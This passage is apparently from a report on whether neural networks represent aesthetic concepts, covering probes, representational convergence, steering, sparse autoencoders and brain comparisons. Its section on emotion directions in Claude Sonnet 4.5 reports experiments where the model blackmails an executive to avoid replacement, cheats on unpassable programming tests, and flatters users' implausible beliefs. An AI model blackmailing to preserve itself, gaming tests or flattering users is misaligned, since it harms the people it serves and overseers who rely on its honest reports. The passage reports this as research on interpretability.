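Later work has considerably weakened the claim for pictures and text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance. Wide networks score higher on some similarity measures even when they have nothing in common, and deep networks score higher because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match. With these effects removed, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close to each other remained.

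Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the remaining agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model had an alignment of 0.135, well above chance. With 15 million pictures, it fell to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, for instance, a vision model may pick out cars in the same pose, while a language model picks out captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had alignments of 0.35 to 0.62. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that overlap between neighbours is weak evidence for full convergence, which would require much stricter kinds of agreement.

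Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, used the neighbour measure to compare DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, with four other networks on AVA photographs. Alignment was distinctly higher on photographs with high aesthetic ratings than on those with low or middling ones. Rusnak infers that the form of beautiful images has a "realist basis", and rejects the view that AVA's ratings express a purely social construction. He also holds that human perception and creation shape what the networks learn, so his position is more moderate than "objective" may suggest. Koepke and colleagues' result about pictures and text barely weakens his finding, because he compares image networks with one another.

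Rusnak anticipates the objection that the networks have just learned Western taste. One of them, VICReg, had learned only from ImageNet pictures, without any text. Another, ChineseCLIP, had trained on Chinese data, but its developers had started its image network from the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, so its results are not independent evidence. The pattern also appeared when he added a collection of mostly Asian artworks rated by Chinese people. To test whether beautiful photographs are just more familiar to the networks, he measured how far the activations they produced were from those produced by ImageNet pictures. The highly rated photographs were further away than the poorly rated ones, which is evidence against an explanation based on familiarity, at least with ImageNet.

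Subject matter could also produce the effect. If the highly rated photographs fall into a few clear groups, such as portraits and sunsets, any two networks will list similar neighbours. Rusnak confirmed that alignment rises when a collection contains fewer kinds of object. He therefore had a network assign every picture to an ImageNet category and kept at most one picture per category, and the difference between beautiful and unattractive pictures remained. This control is incomplete because ImageNet treats more than a hundred breeds of dog as separate categories, so a collection with one picture per category can still contain many pictures of dogs.

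Alignment may also track how easy a photograph is to recognise, which these controls do not address. Photographs that win votes from amateur photographers tend to be sharp and well lit, with one clear subject, and networks may represent blurred or cluttered photographs less similarly. Being easy to recognise contributes to a photograph's score but isn't the same as beauty. Comparing photographs of equal sharpness and clutter would test this explanation.

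Even if beauty itself causes the alignment, the alignment is weak evidence that beauty has an objective basis. Rusnak concedes that people largely filter the photographs they upload by aesthetic quality, and he thinks this is partly why networks learn about beauty. But a convention for making good photographs would also leave traces in the pixels, and different networks trained on those photographs would all pick them up. Someone who thinks beauty is conventional can therefore accept everything Rusnak measured. The dispute is about whether the same pictures would still stand out under different conventions, which networks trained on existing photographs cannot settle.

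Kovalenko and colleagues, including Rusnak, later warned that "agreement is not validation" when two models give similar scores. They used NIMA and a second scorer, SAAN, to rate parts of scanned buildings, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.98. Both scorers had received the same cut-out regions of the same images, which probably explains much of the match. On ordinary photographs cut up in the same way, SAAN's scores had almost no relation to people's votes.

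### Readable is not the same as represented

The main objection to the probing studies is that the probe learned from human ratings. Suppose a network has some units that respond to lakes and others that respond to litter. A probe could give the first group positive weights and the second negative ones, and predict the beauty of new photographs quite well. The network would represent lakes and litter, but only the probe would contain the preference for lakes, learned from the ratings. Testing the probe on pictures left out of the fitting ensures that it has learned something general, but the preference still comes from the people who rated the pictures.

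Several of the results fit this description. The activations that predict beauty also predict arousal and valence, and beauty differs only in its somewhat higher score. The face probe's failure is what we would expect if probes predict beauty from different features for each kind of picture. An object-recognition network outputs category names and may not use beauty to produce them. If it doesn't, its activations carry information about beauty without representing it.

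Shared internal structure between networks does not show what that structure represents, an objection that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises against the convergence hypothesis. For example, a pattern that many networks share and that accompanies high ratings might represent beauty or merely a subject in sharp focus.

Still, ordinary visual learning must produce most of the features needed for a decent prediction, since untrained networks did so much worse, and a weighted sum of those features is enough to make it. In the caption study, Conwell and colleagues call this argument "representational sufficiency". They argue that whatever the brain does to get from seeing a picture to finding it beautiful need not be more complicated than such a weighted sum. That is a claim about people, and it extends only as far as the probes' accuracy. It leaves open whether people's feelings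 also contribute, and it does not require the networks to have the concept of beauty.

The distinction matters if a builder wants the network to recognise beauty in kinds of picture that were not in the probe's training data, but not if they only want to sort holiday photographs.

### Asking without training

Models that handle both pictures and words can be tested without a probe, by comparing pictures directly with the word "beautiful". CLIP and similar models turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers in the same space. Kovalenko and colleagues scored parts of buildings by their similarity to the phrase "beautiful object". At first, the scores that five models gave to different kinds of part were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.035. Some of the disagreement came from the names of the parts, since "decoration" may lie closer to "beautiful" than "floor" does, and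 by a different amount in each model. When the researchers removed the component of each score that came from the part's name, the average correlation rose to 0.352. Nobody has yet asked people to rate the same buildings, so the scores might still have little to do with human taste.

*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) compared the ratings that six open vision-language models gave photographs with people's ratings. Each model rated pictures from 1 to 10, and its score for a picture was the average of the ten possible answers, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. A 60 per cent chance of 7 and a 40 per cent chance of 8 thus counted as 7.4. On 3,000 photographs from PARA, the average of the six models had a rank correlation of 0.835 with people's average ratings. Individual models ranged from 0.683 to 0.828, and GPT-5 had scored 0.735 in an earlier test. The six models together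 did better than Q-Align, which reached 0.694, but not as well as models trained on PARA's own ratings.

This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the model combined the ingredients itself and nobody fitted any weights to the ratings. But "never taught" is only roughly true of these models. Their training text surely includes much writing about good photographs, and it may include PARA. Jadhav and colleagues looked for signs that it does by comparing the models' performance on PARA's training and test photographs. One model did noticeably better on the training photographs, and leaving that model out raised the group's score slightly, to 0.845. However, this check would not detect a model that had seen both sets.

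Prompting, like probing, has trouble predicting one person's ratings, especially of art. The six models' ratings correlated with one person's ratings at 0.60 for photographs but only 0.28 for artworks. Fitting a probe to ten of a person's own ratings does not fix this. In earlier work that Jadhav and colleagues cite, such probes reached about 0.39 for photographs, while asking the model reached 0.57.

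A model's default taste may also be closer to some people's than to others'. *AesBiasBench* (2025) compared the ratings of 19 models with those of different groups of people. When the prompt named no group, nearly all the models' ratings were closest to those of university-educated women aged 22 to 25. A builder who relies on a prompt is therefore choosing whose judgement to copy, perhaps without knowing it.

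Chatbots' ratings of faces show how a model can get the order right and still judge differently from people. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots, all since superseded, to rate 102 faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice, though their results don't make automated ratings look especially good. Versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 with people's average ratings, and Grok had 0.58. A typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with everyone else's, but the chatbots had an advantage because their ratings were averaged over 6 to 41 runs.

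The chatbots' ratings averaged 4.4 to 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for people's. Developers' efforts to make chatbots agreeable may explain this. Subtracting a constant would correct the higher averages, but not the differences in what the ratings depended on. With age and ethnicity held equal, people rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the chatbots' gap was only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

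## Testing whether an internal state stands for the concept

In 2016, soon after Yahoo released its pornography classifier, the machine-learning researcher Gabriel Goh used it to generate pictures, to find out what it responds to. As he describes in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, he connected it to a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a natural-looking picture. He started with random numbers, scored the resulting picture with the classifier, and repeatedly adjusted the numbers to raise the score, leaving both networks' weights unchanged. The final pictures were clearly pornographic.

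Goh also adjusted the numbers to make the score fall. Random pictures from the generator looked like abstract art and already scored low, but the lowest-scoring pictures all showed pastoral scenes, with hills and streams.

The classifier's last layer makes this possible. It has one output for "pornographic", p, and another for "safe", s, and the score is

score = exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(s)).

If both outputs are 1, the score is 0.5. If a valley in the background raises s to 4 and leaves p at 1, the score falls to 0.05. The classifier therefore treats hills and streams as evidence against pornography. Goh thought this was a fair rule of thumb, since little pornography has such a background, and suspected that the classifier learned it from the safe pictures in Yahoo's training set. The classifier was less reliable on generated deserts, giving scores of 0.5 or more to three of the five that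 Goh presented as safe. Desert sand had also misled Fleck and Forsyth's program twenty years earlier.

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that pornography has no opposite, so these landscapes do not show one. People define "non-pornographic" only by what it excludes. Yahoo's engineers needed examples of it, however, and their choice gave an open-ended category definite content, which users cannot inspect because Yahoo withheld the pictures. This is plausible, but the generator may also have contributed, since one trained mostly on interiors might have produced kitchens instead.

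Offert also argues that such pictures impose human terms on the network's states. Without the generator, the procedure tends to produce meaningless noise that excites the network just as well. Researchers therefore restrict it to natural-looking images, and viewers then describe the state by what they recognise. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, adds that the pictures change with the starting point and the random seed, and that they don't show what would happen if someone removed the state. The pictures are a good source of guesses about what a network has learned, but the guesses need testing.

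### Probes and control labels

The weakest test is whether a probe can read the concept from the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe usually turns its weighted sum into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c))).

Suppose the weights are 1 and −1 and c is −1. A vase with activations of 3 and 1 gives a sum of 1, which the probe converts to a 73 per cent chance that people call it delicate. A vase with activations of 1 and 2 gives a sum of −2, which converts to a 12 per cent chance. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that make people's actual verdicts as probable as possible.

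If a network has n activations, a linear probe can nearly always fit any set of yes-or-no labels on n + 1 pictures. Testing the probe on new pictures can reveal this overfitting, but it may not reveal that the probe has only learned which subjects people like.

Control labels help to detect when a probe has memorised words. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed them in 2019 for probes that read grammar from language models. They gave each word an arbitrary category, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and fitted a probe to both the arbitrary categories and the real ones. If a probe does about equally well on both, it has probably memorised the words.

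A similar test for beauty would give each kind of subject an arbitrary score, say 6 for dogs and 2 for waterfalls. If a probe predicted these scores for new pictures as accurately as it predicted real beauty ratings, its success would show little more than that the network can tell dogs from waterfalls. If it predicted the real ratings much better, the activations would be organised in a way that specifically suits predicting beauty, though the network might not use that information.

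### Directions from contrasting examples

A simpler way to find a candidate state is to average the activations for examples of the concept and subtract the average for other examples:

v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it).

Suppose two calm passages produce activations of (5, 1) and (7, 3), and two other passages produce (2, 2) and (4, 2). The averages are (6, 2) and (3, 2), so their difference, v, is (3, 0). Only the first unit distinguishes the calm passages from the others. To score a new passage, a researcher measures how far its activations extend along v. A passage at (5, 4) scores 5 and one at (2, 9) scores 2, because the second unit doesn't affect the score.

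The direction found for a concept depends on the examples used to find it. Freiesleben imagines a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so the direction for "basketball" might be a direction for "orange". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues more generally that a set of examples never fixes a meaning. A network that seems to recognise aeroplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

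Careful matching removes some of these alternatives. *PEAK* (2026) used 100 pairs of prompts to find the states for nudity in an image generator. GPT-5.5 wrote each pair to differ only in nudity. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a photograph of a naked woman, and the second is the same prompt without the word "naked". Subject, style and picture quality are the same in both, so they should cancel out.

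The next test is to apply the state to kinds of cases not used to find it, such as a blue basketball and an orange. Agreement on these is stronger evidence than a high score on more pictures like the first ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for a network's concepts without choosing them in advance. Examining single units works poorly because many respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A common explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping directions. Researchers call these directions features and train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

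In the form that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, an encoder converts the activations x into feature values z, and a decoder uses these to rebuild the activations as x̂:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂.

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are adjustable numbers, and σ sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that are not zero),

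so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately from as few features as possible.

For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the activations by each direction gives 3, 4 and 5. With a threshold of 4.5, only the third feature stays active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. The first two features could also rebuild it, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the penalty would be twice as large because two features would be active.

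A real autoencoder may have tens of thousands of unnamed features. Each is labeled, usually by a language model, based on the inputs that activate it most. With so many features, some feature will match almost any concept by chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, estimated how large a chance match could be by shuffling their samples between groups 200 times and recording the largest difference that any feature showed.

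*D-Scope* (2026) describes a careful test for a nudity feature in an image generator. The researchers wrote nude and non-nude versions of 40 scenes, using half the scenes to choose the feature and the other half to test it. They added 40 test pictures likely to cause errors, including swimwear, sports clothing, close-ups of faces and bare limbs. People labelled what each picture showed, since generators do not always follow the prompt. After the researchers removed unclear cases, 77 pictures remained for choosing the feature and 118 for testing it. The swimwear matters most because, without it, a feature that responds to bare skin would pass. But all the pictures came from a generator, and passing the test shows at most that a feature stands for nudity, not obscenity.

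### Steering

A state may track a concept everywhere and still be a by-product. The strongest of these tests is to change the state and see whether behaviour changes in the expected way. The simplest kind of steering adds a direction to the activations h while the model is running:

h′ = h + c·v̂,

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and c is the strength. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4) with a strength of 2 gives (4.2, 5.6). A negative strength pushes the other way.

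With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead fix one feature at a chosen value α. They add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so that only this feature's contribution changes. If its value was z and its direction is d, the new activations are

x′ = x + (α − z)d.

In the example above, raising the third feature from 5 to 10 changes (3, 4) to (6, 8), and setting it to 0 gives (0, 0).

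Adding a nudity feature tests whether it can cause an image generator to draw nude figures, while removing it tests whether the generator depends on it to draw them when asked. In both tests, the generator's other behaviour should stay mostly unchanged, because a generator that can no longer draw people at all will also stop drawing nudes.

*Concept Steerers* (2025) uses features from an autoencoder to add, remove or adjust nudity in generated pictures. The autoencoder takes its input from the part of the generator that processes the prompt, and it needs training only once, whatever concept a user later wants to change. Such steering mainly shows how the generator represents a request for nudity and doesn't show how a network recognises nudity in a photograph.

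Comparable experiments on beauty are harder to find. *From Concepts to Judgments* predicts ratings from a weighted sum of qualities such as composition, which the researchers added to a network trained for other purposes. Changing the composition score must therefore change the predicted rating, but the model's success does not show that the original network uses those qualities for anything. The most thorough experiments of this kind concern emotion.

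### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal states that stand for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in total. Each story had a character who felt that emotion. The instructions banned the word and its synonyms, so the model had to show the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

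The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token (a token is a word or part of one), by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average over all the emotions from each of these averages. They also removed the main patterns of variation in activations from emotionally neutral dialogues, though their general findings held without this step. This gave them one direction per emotion, mostly measured about two-thirds of the way through the network.

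The directions responded to new kinds of text. In a large collection of ordinary documents, each was most active on passages that expressed its emotion. They also responded to situations that named no emotion. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes a test in which a user tells the model how much Tylenol, a painkiller, they have taken. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction becomes more active and the "calm" direction less active. In a similar prompt, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose, but only in the later layers. Because the two prompts differ by only one digit, a reaction to frightening words alone would not explain this result.

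Sofroniew and colleagues also built a probe that failed this kind of test. To find out whether the model keeps a lasting record of a character's mood, they fitted the probe to dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or never mentioned one of 15 emotions. On dialogues kept out of the fitting, it was right 71 to 83 per cent of the time in four of the five conditions and 39 per cent in the other, against about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, a problem that testing on held-out dialogues alone would have missed.

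The layout of the 171 directions resembles the way people judge emotions. The line along which the directions vary most runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounts for 26 per cent of the variation. The second line accounts for 15 per cent and roughly separates calm emotions from intense ones. For the 45 words that also appear in an earlier study of people, positions on the first line correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with ratings of intensity at 0.66.

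This match is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers were not surprised by it and expected a simple model of word meanings to show much the same structure. Two broad dimensions are also too few to distinguish guilt from shame, so the match does not show whether the model's version of a particular emotion is the same as people's. The model also wrote the stories, and the researchers checked only ten for each of 30 emotions by hand.

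In the first steering experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated "blissful" more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

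The researchers then added one emotion's direction to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding the direction correlated at 0.85 with the emotion's original link to the model's preferences. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

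In the second set of experiments, the model played an email assistant that learns that a company executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released one too often recognised the scenario as a test. They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and recorded how often it cheated. The table shows the results for one version of each experiment, with steering at 5 per cent of the typical length of the activations.

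| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The increases are better evidence than the decreases, because blackmail takes planning and almost any disturbance might disrupt it. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" each reduced it. It is much harder to see how a meaningless disturbance would more than triple it. Across all seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. In one example the steered model cheated in calm, methodical prose, so the direction affected more than emotional tone.

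Steering the model toward "loving", "happy" or "calm" also made it more likely to flatter users with implausible beliefs, and steering it away from these made it harsher. When a user believed their paintings predicted disasters, the model steered toward "loving" told them this was a gift.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", but do not claim that the model feels anything, or that emotion directions are the only cause of blackmail or cheating. The same directions also respond to users and fictional characters, so they are not specific to the assistant. The researchers found no lasting mood either. The directions track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had bad news stays sad while reading something cheerful.

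The study shows that a language model can have an internal state for a concept, but it is only indirect evidence about beauty or obscenity. A character's desperation helps predict what the character will do next, so ordinary training on text favors tracking it. A vase's delicacy is probably much less useful for predicting the text that follows. A similar study of delicacy could compare the model's activations on matched descriptions of delicate and clumsy objects, find the direction that separates them, and check whether steering along it changes which vase the model chooses but not its estimate of the vase's weight.

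### When the label is not the cause

People usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it, but the name may not describe how the feature affects behaviour. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that was most active when the model stated that it was only an AI, so the natural label was "AI self-disclaimer". Without amplification, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers. Instead, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher at a moderately high strength, and the disclaimers disappeared at twice that strength.

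Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so some of the change was probably damage. In a second model, Gemma-2-2B, suppressing a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a voice that spoke as "we", and the text remained coherent by every measure the researchers used. However, when they screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, they found no other coherent switch. They attribute this to the model's writing breaking down before the intervention was strong enough to change its style. It is therefore unknown how common such switches are.

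Testing one feature at a time can also hide what it does. Three of Qwen's features seemed to concern philosophy and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three produced sentences with placeholders where the content should be. The strict form of this failure appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers added random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. The random directions also reduced the variety of words in the text by about a third.

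Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, even confident explanations of single units had little causal success. In the other, the features that best matched a concept in the input were rarely the ones that best produced it in the output.

Better labels reduce the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features by matching them to the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches and used them to steer the model. The labels predicted the effects of steering surprisingly well, even when the researchers chose features only by how well they matched the tags. Steering with these features worked much better than an influential 2025 benchmark had suggested, though still not as well as asking the model to write about the topic. The result applies to the best-matched features, and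 most of an autoencoder's features have no such match.

The emotion study used averaged directions instead of autoencoder features, but steering strength mattered there too. Mild steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, while strong steering reduced it because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Exposing the affair is still angry behaviour, so the label still fits, even though the blackmail rate alone would seem to contradict it. Someone who wants to remove a nudity feature from an image generator should likewise try several strengths, compare the effect with that of random directions, and look at the pictures as well as the nudity score.

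### One cause behind many verdicts

A criterion from philosophy explains why changing a state is better evidence than reading it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes it from the philosopher Martin Davies, who asked in 1990 when a system has "tacit knowledge" of a rule. Davies's term covers more than the tacit concepts of this report, because the rule may be easy to state. But the system must not store the rule in a form that someone can simply read off.

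Davies distinguishes tacit knowledge from merely behaving as the rule says. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might conform to a rule about ears and equally well to one about pupils. To have tacit knowledge, it must meet three conditions:

1. Its inputs and outputs mean something.
2. Cases that are alike in meaning pass through a common cause inside the system.
3. The inputs for those cases share a property that leads them to that cause.

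The second condition is the most important. A network might answer "Paris" to twenty questions about the Eiffel Tower because it has memorised twenty separate answers, or because one internal state causes all twenty. The answers would be the same in both cases, but an intervention would distinguish them. Changing a memorised answer affects only one question, whereas changing the shared state affects all twenty without affecting questions about Berlin.

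Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition, because the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar enough for the network to process them the same way, and that language models meet this standard. She relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to most ways of asking where the tower was and left most unrelated facts intact.

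She calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or changed unrelated answers. Later researchers found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layer where the fact seemed to be located, so the cause may be spread over several layers.

If a model had such a common cause for delicacy, weakening it should make the model less likely to call vases, drawings or melodies delicate, without changing its answers about their age or price. Such a cause is compatible with Sibley's claim that each delicate thing is delicate in its own way, because many different combinations of features could lead to the same state. The "desperate" direction meets Davies's criterion fairly well because it affected both blackmail and programming, though many other directions also affected blackmail.

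### Why the concept may not be a human one

Freiesleben proposes a similar standard. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. He finds that single units seldom meet this standard. In one study of image networks, the best units overlapped by at most 30 per cent with the regions where people saw the concept, and the researchers accepted an overlap as low as 4 per cent as a match. As many as 37 units in one network counted as detectors for "aeroplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on the related class by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

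This is a strong argument against looking for concepts in single units, but it is weaker against directions spread over many units, such as those in the emotion study. Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts along with others that people do not use. For example, an image network may recognise sweaters by a fine texture that they reliably have but people ignore.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) give two reasons why the overlap with human concepts may be limited. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and they use the same concepts for many tasks. A classifier has one task and doesn't need to communicate, so a shortcut may work just as well. Both reasons apply to Yahoo's classifier, but much less to a large language model, which learns from human communication and has to handle almost every subject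 people write about.

The methods are also biased towards human concepts, because a researcher who wants a direction for delicacy has to supply examples of delicate things. The researcher will get a direction whether or not the network itself uses that category. If every delicate vase in the examples had a certain sheen, the direction might stand for the sheen. It could still predict people's verdicts on similar vases, and steering with it could change the model's verdicts too. The researcher would discover the mistake only by testing a delicate vase with a matt surface.

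## Comparing the model's states with human perception and feeling

A direction for delicacy could pass all these tests and still have little in common with what happens in a person who finds a vase delicate. Comparing a network with a brain raises the same problem as comparing two networks, because nobody knows which unit corresponds to which nerve cell, if any does.

### Comparing lists of differences

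In representational similarity analysis, researchers again compare how each system relates a set of items, but they measure how different each pair is instead of listing neighbours. If two pictures produce similar activity in the brain, they should also produce similar activations in a network that works like the brain. According to *Representational geometry*, matching the network's units to brain cells directly would generally take a separate experiment.

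In this invented example, four pictures produce activations in two network units and activity in three voxels, the small cubes a scanner divides the brain into.

| | Network units | Brain voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 5, 1 | 2, 0, 6 |
| Waterfall | 4, 1 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Vase | 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| Rubbish heap | 1, 5 | 6, 3, 1 |

To find how different two pictures are, we can add up the gaps between their numbers. For the lake and the vase, the gaps add up to 4 + 1 = 5 in the network and 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 in the brain. (Real studies more often use one minus the correlation between the two patterns.) Four pictures make six pairs:

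| Pair | Difference in network | Difference in brain |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, waterfall | 1 | 3 |
| Lake, vase | 5 | 7 |
| Lake, rubbish heap | 8 | 12 |
| Waterfall, vase | 4 | 4 |
| Waterfall, rubbish heap | 7 | 9 |
| Vase, rubbish heap | 3 | 5 |

The two columns correlate at 0.95. Real studies use more pictures. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118, which make 6,903 pairs.

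Even when the score is 0.95, the method can't distinguish a system that prefers lakes to rubbish from one that prefers rubbish to lakes, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying beauty. If we replace every network activation a with 6 − a, the lake has the lowest activation wherever it used to have the highest, but the size of every gap stays the same, and so does the score.

A high score doesn't identify one mechanism either. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks of different designs with a late stage of human visual processing. After training on a task and some fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted the brain responses well. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions along which networks' activations vary. When they kept fewer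 than ten of the dimensions each network shared most with other networks, its similarity to the human brain hardly changed. A few broad distinctions can evidently produce most of a high score, and the distinction between delicate and insipid is unlikely to be among them.

If a network correlates strongly with two kinds of human data, it also doesn't follow that the two kinds resemble each other. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* describes a case in which people's behaviour and their brain scans both correlated strongly with a network but had strikingly different structures. Two lists can each correlate at 0.7 with a third and have zero correlation with each other.

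### How a brain comes to like a painting

*Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed brain study of aesthetic judgement. The researchers scanned only six people, but each looked at 1,000 paintings over four days, which made it possible to analyse every person separately. Each painting appeared for three seconds, and the person then rated how much they liked it from 0 to 3.

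The researchers predicted these ratings with two models. The simpler one was a weighted sum of a painting's features, with separate weights for each person. Some were low-level features that a program can measure, such as average hue and brightness. Thirteen people with experience of art had rated the high-level features, such as whether a painting is abstract or concrete, and still or dynamic. The other model was VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects and then adapted to predict average ratings of art. Both models predicted all six people's ratings better than chance, with similar accuracy.

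The brain scans showed an order like that of the network's layers. Early visual areas mostly tracked the low-level features, and later visual areas increasingly tracked the high-level ones. Activity in early areas also correlated best with the network's early layers, and activity in later areas with its deeper layers. An untrained copy of the network did not reproduce this pattern. In a stricter reanalysis, the order was clear in five of the six people.

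In all six people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, rose with how much they liked a painting. Regions at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe carried both low-level and high-level features. Their activity became coupled to the medial prefrontal area while people looked at a painting but not between paintings, and the visual areas showed almost no coupling of this kind. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that the brain extracts features, collects them in these intermediate regions and then combines them into a value. The results fit that account, but they are all correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not show which way the information flows.

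The brain's resemblance to the network is also mostly in the features. Earlier studies found that the medial prefrontal cortex, where a painting's value appears, also tracks how pleasant people find tastes, smells, music and faces. The network's output layer only produces the rating. Even if both systems combine similar features in a similar way, only the person uses the result for anything beyond reporting it.

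People's feelings can also change how they see. *Seeing Through Feeling* (Vukosav, Zuber and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on emotion and vision, reports that the amygdala, which helps detect emotionally important things, sends signals back to the visual cortex that strengthen its response to them. VGG-16 has no such loop, because its layers run in one direction and the final score cannot affect how it processes the picture.

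Much less is known about dislike, which matters more for a concept like obscenity. *Neural correlates of negative aesthetic evaluations in visual art* pools earlier scanning studies, but it had data from only 278 people on negative reactions to art, compared with 2,555 on reactions to unpleasant photographs.

### Low activity and pleasant colours

Some researchers think that part of aesthetic pleasure arises within vision itself. Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025) proposed in *Less is more* that people like pictures that take the visual system less energy to process. They counted how many units of VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, were active for each of 4,914 photographs, and compared the counts with ratings from 1,118 people. Pictures that activated fewer units tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.16. When they gave each layer its own weight and used total activity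 instead of a count, their predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.397.

In brain scans of four people who had looked at the same photographs, activity in most visual areas was slightly lower for the better-liked pictures. The strongest correlation between activity and liking was −0.102, in an area that responds to places. An area important for recognising objects showed no correlation.

A correlation of −0.102 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance, although Tang and colleagues call this strong evidence. They also state in their summary that the relationship appears only in the trained network, but 396 of 1,000 untrained copies had significant negative correlations too, 18 of them stronger than the trained network's. With weighted layers, the correlations in some untrained copies reached 0.317, so simple properties of the pictures probably explain much of the result. A network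 also does not save energy when its units are inactive, at least on ordinary hardware, because the computer carries out the same multiplications for every picture. If people find pictures pleasant when they take little energy to process, the network can only help to estimate that energy.

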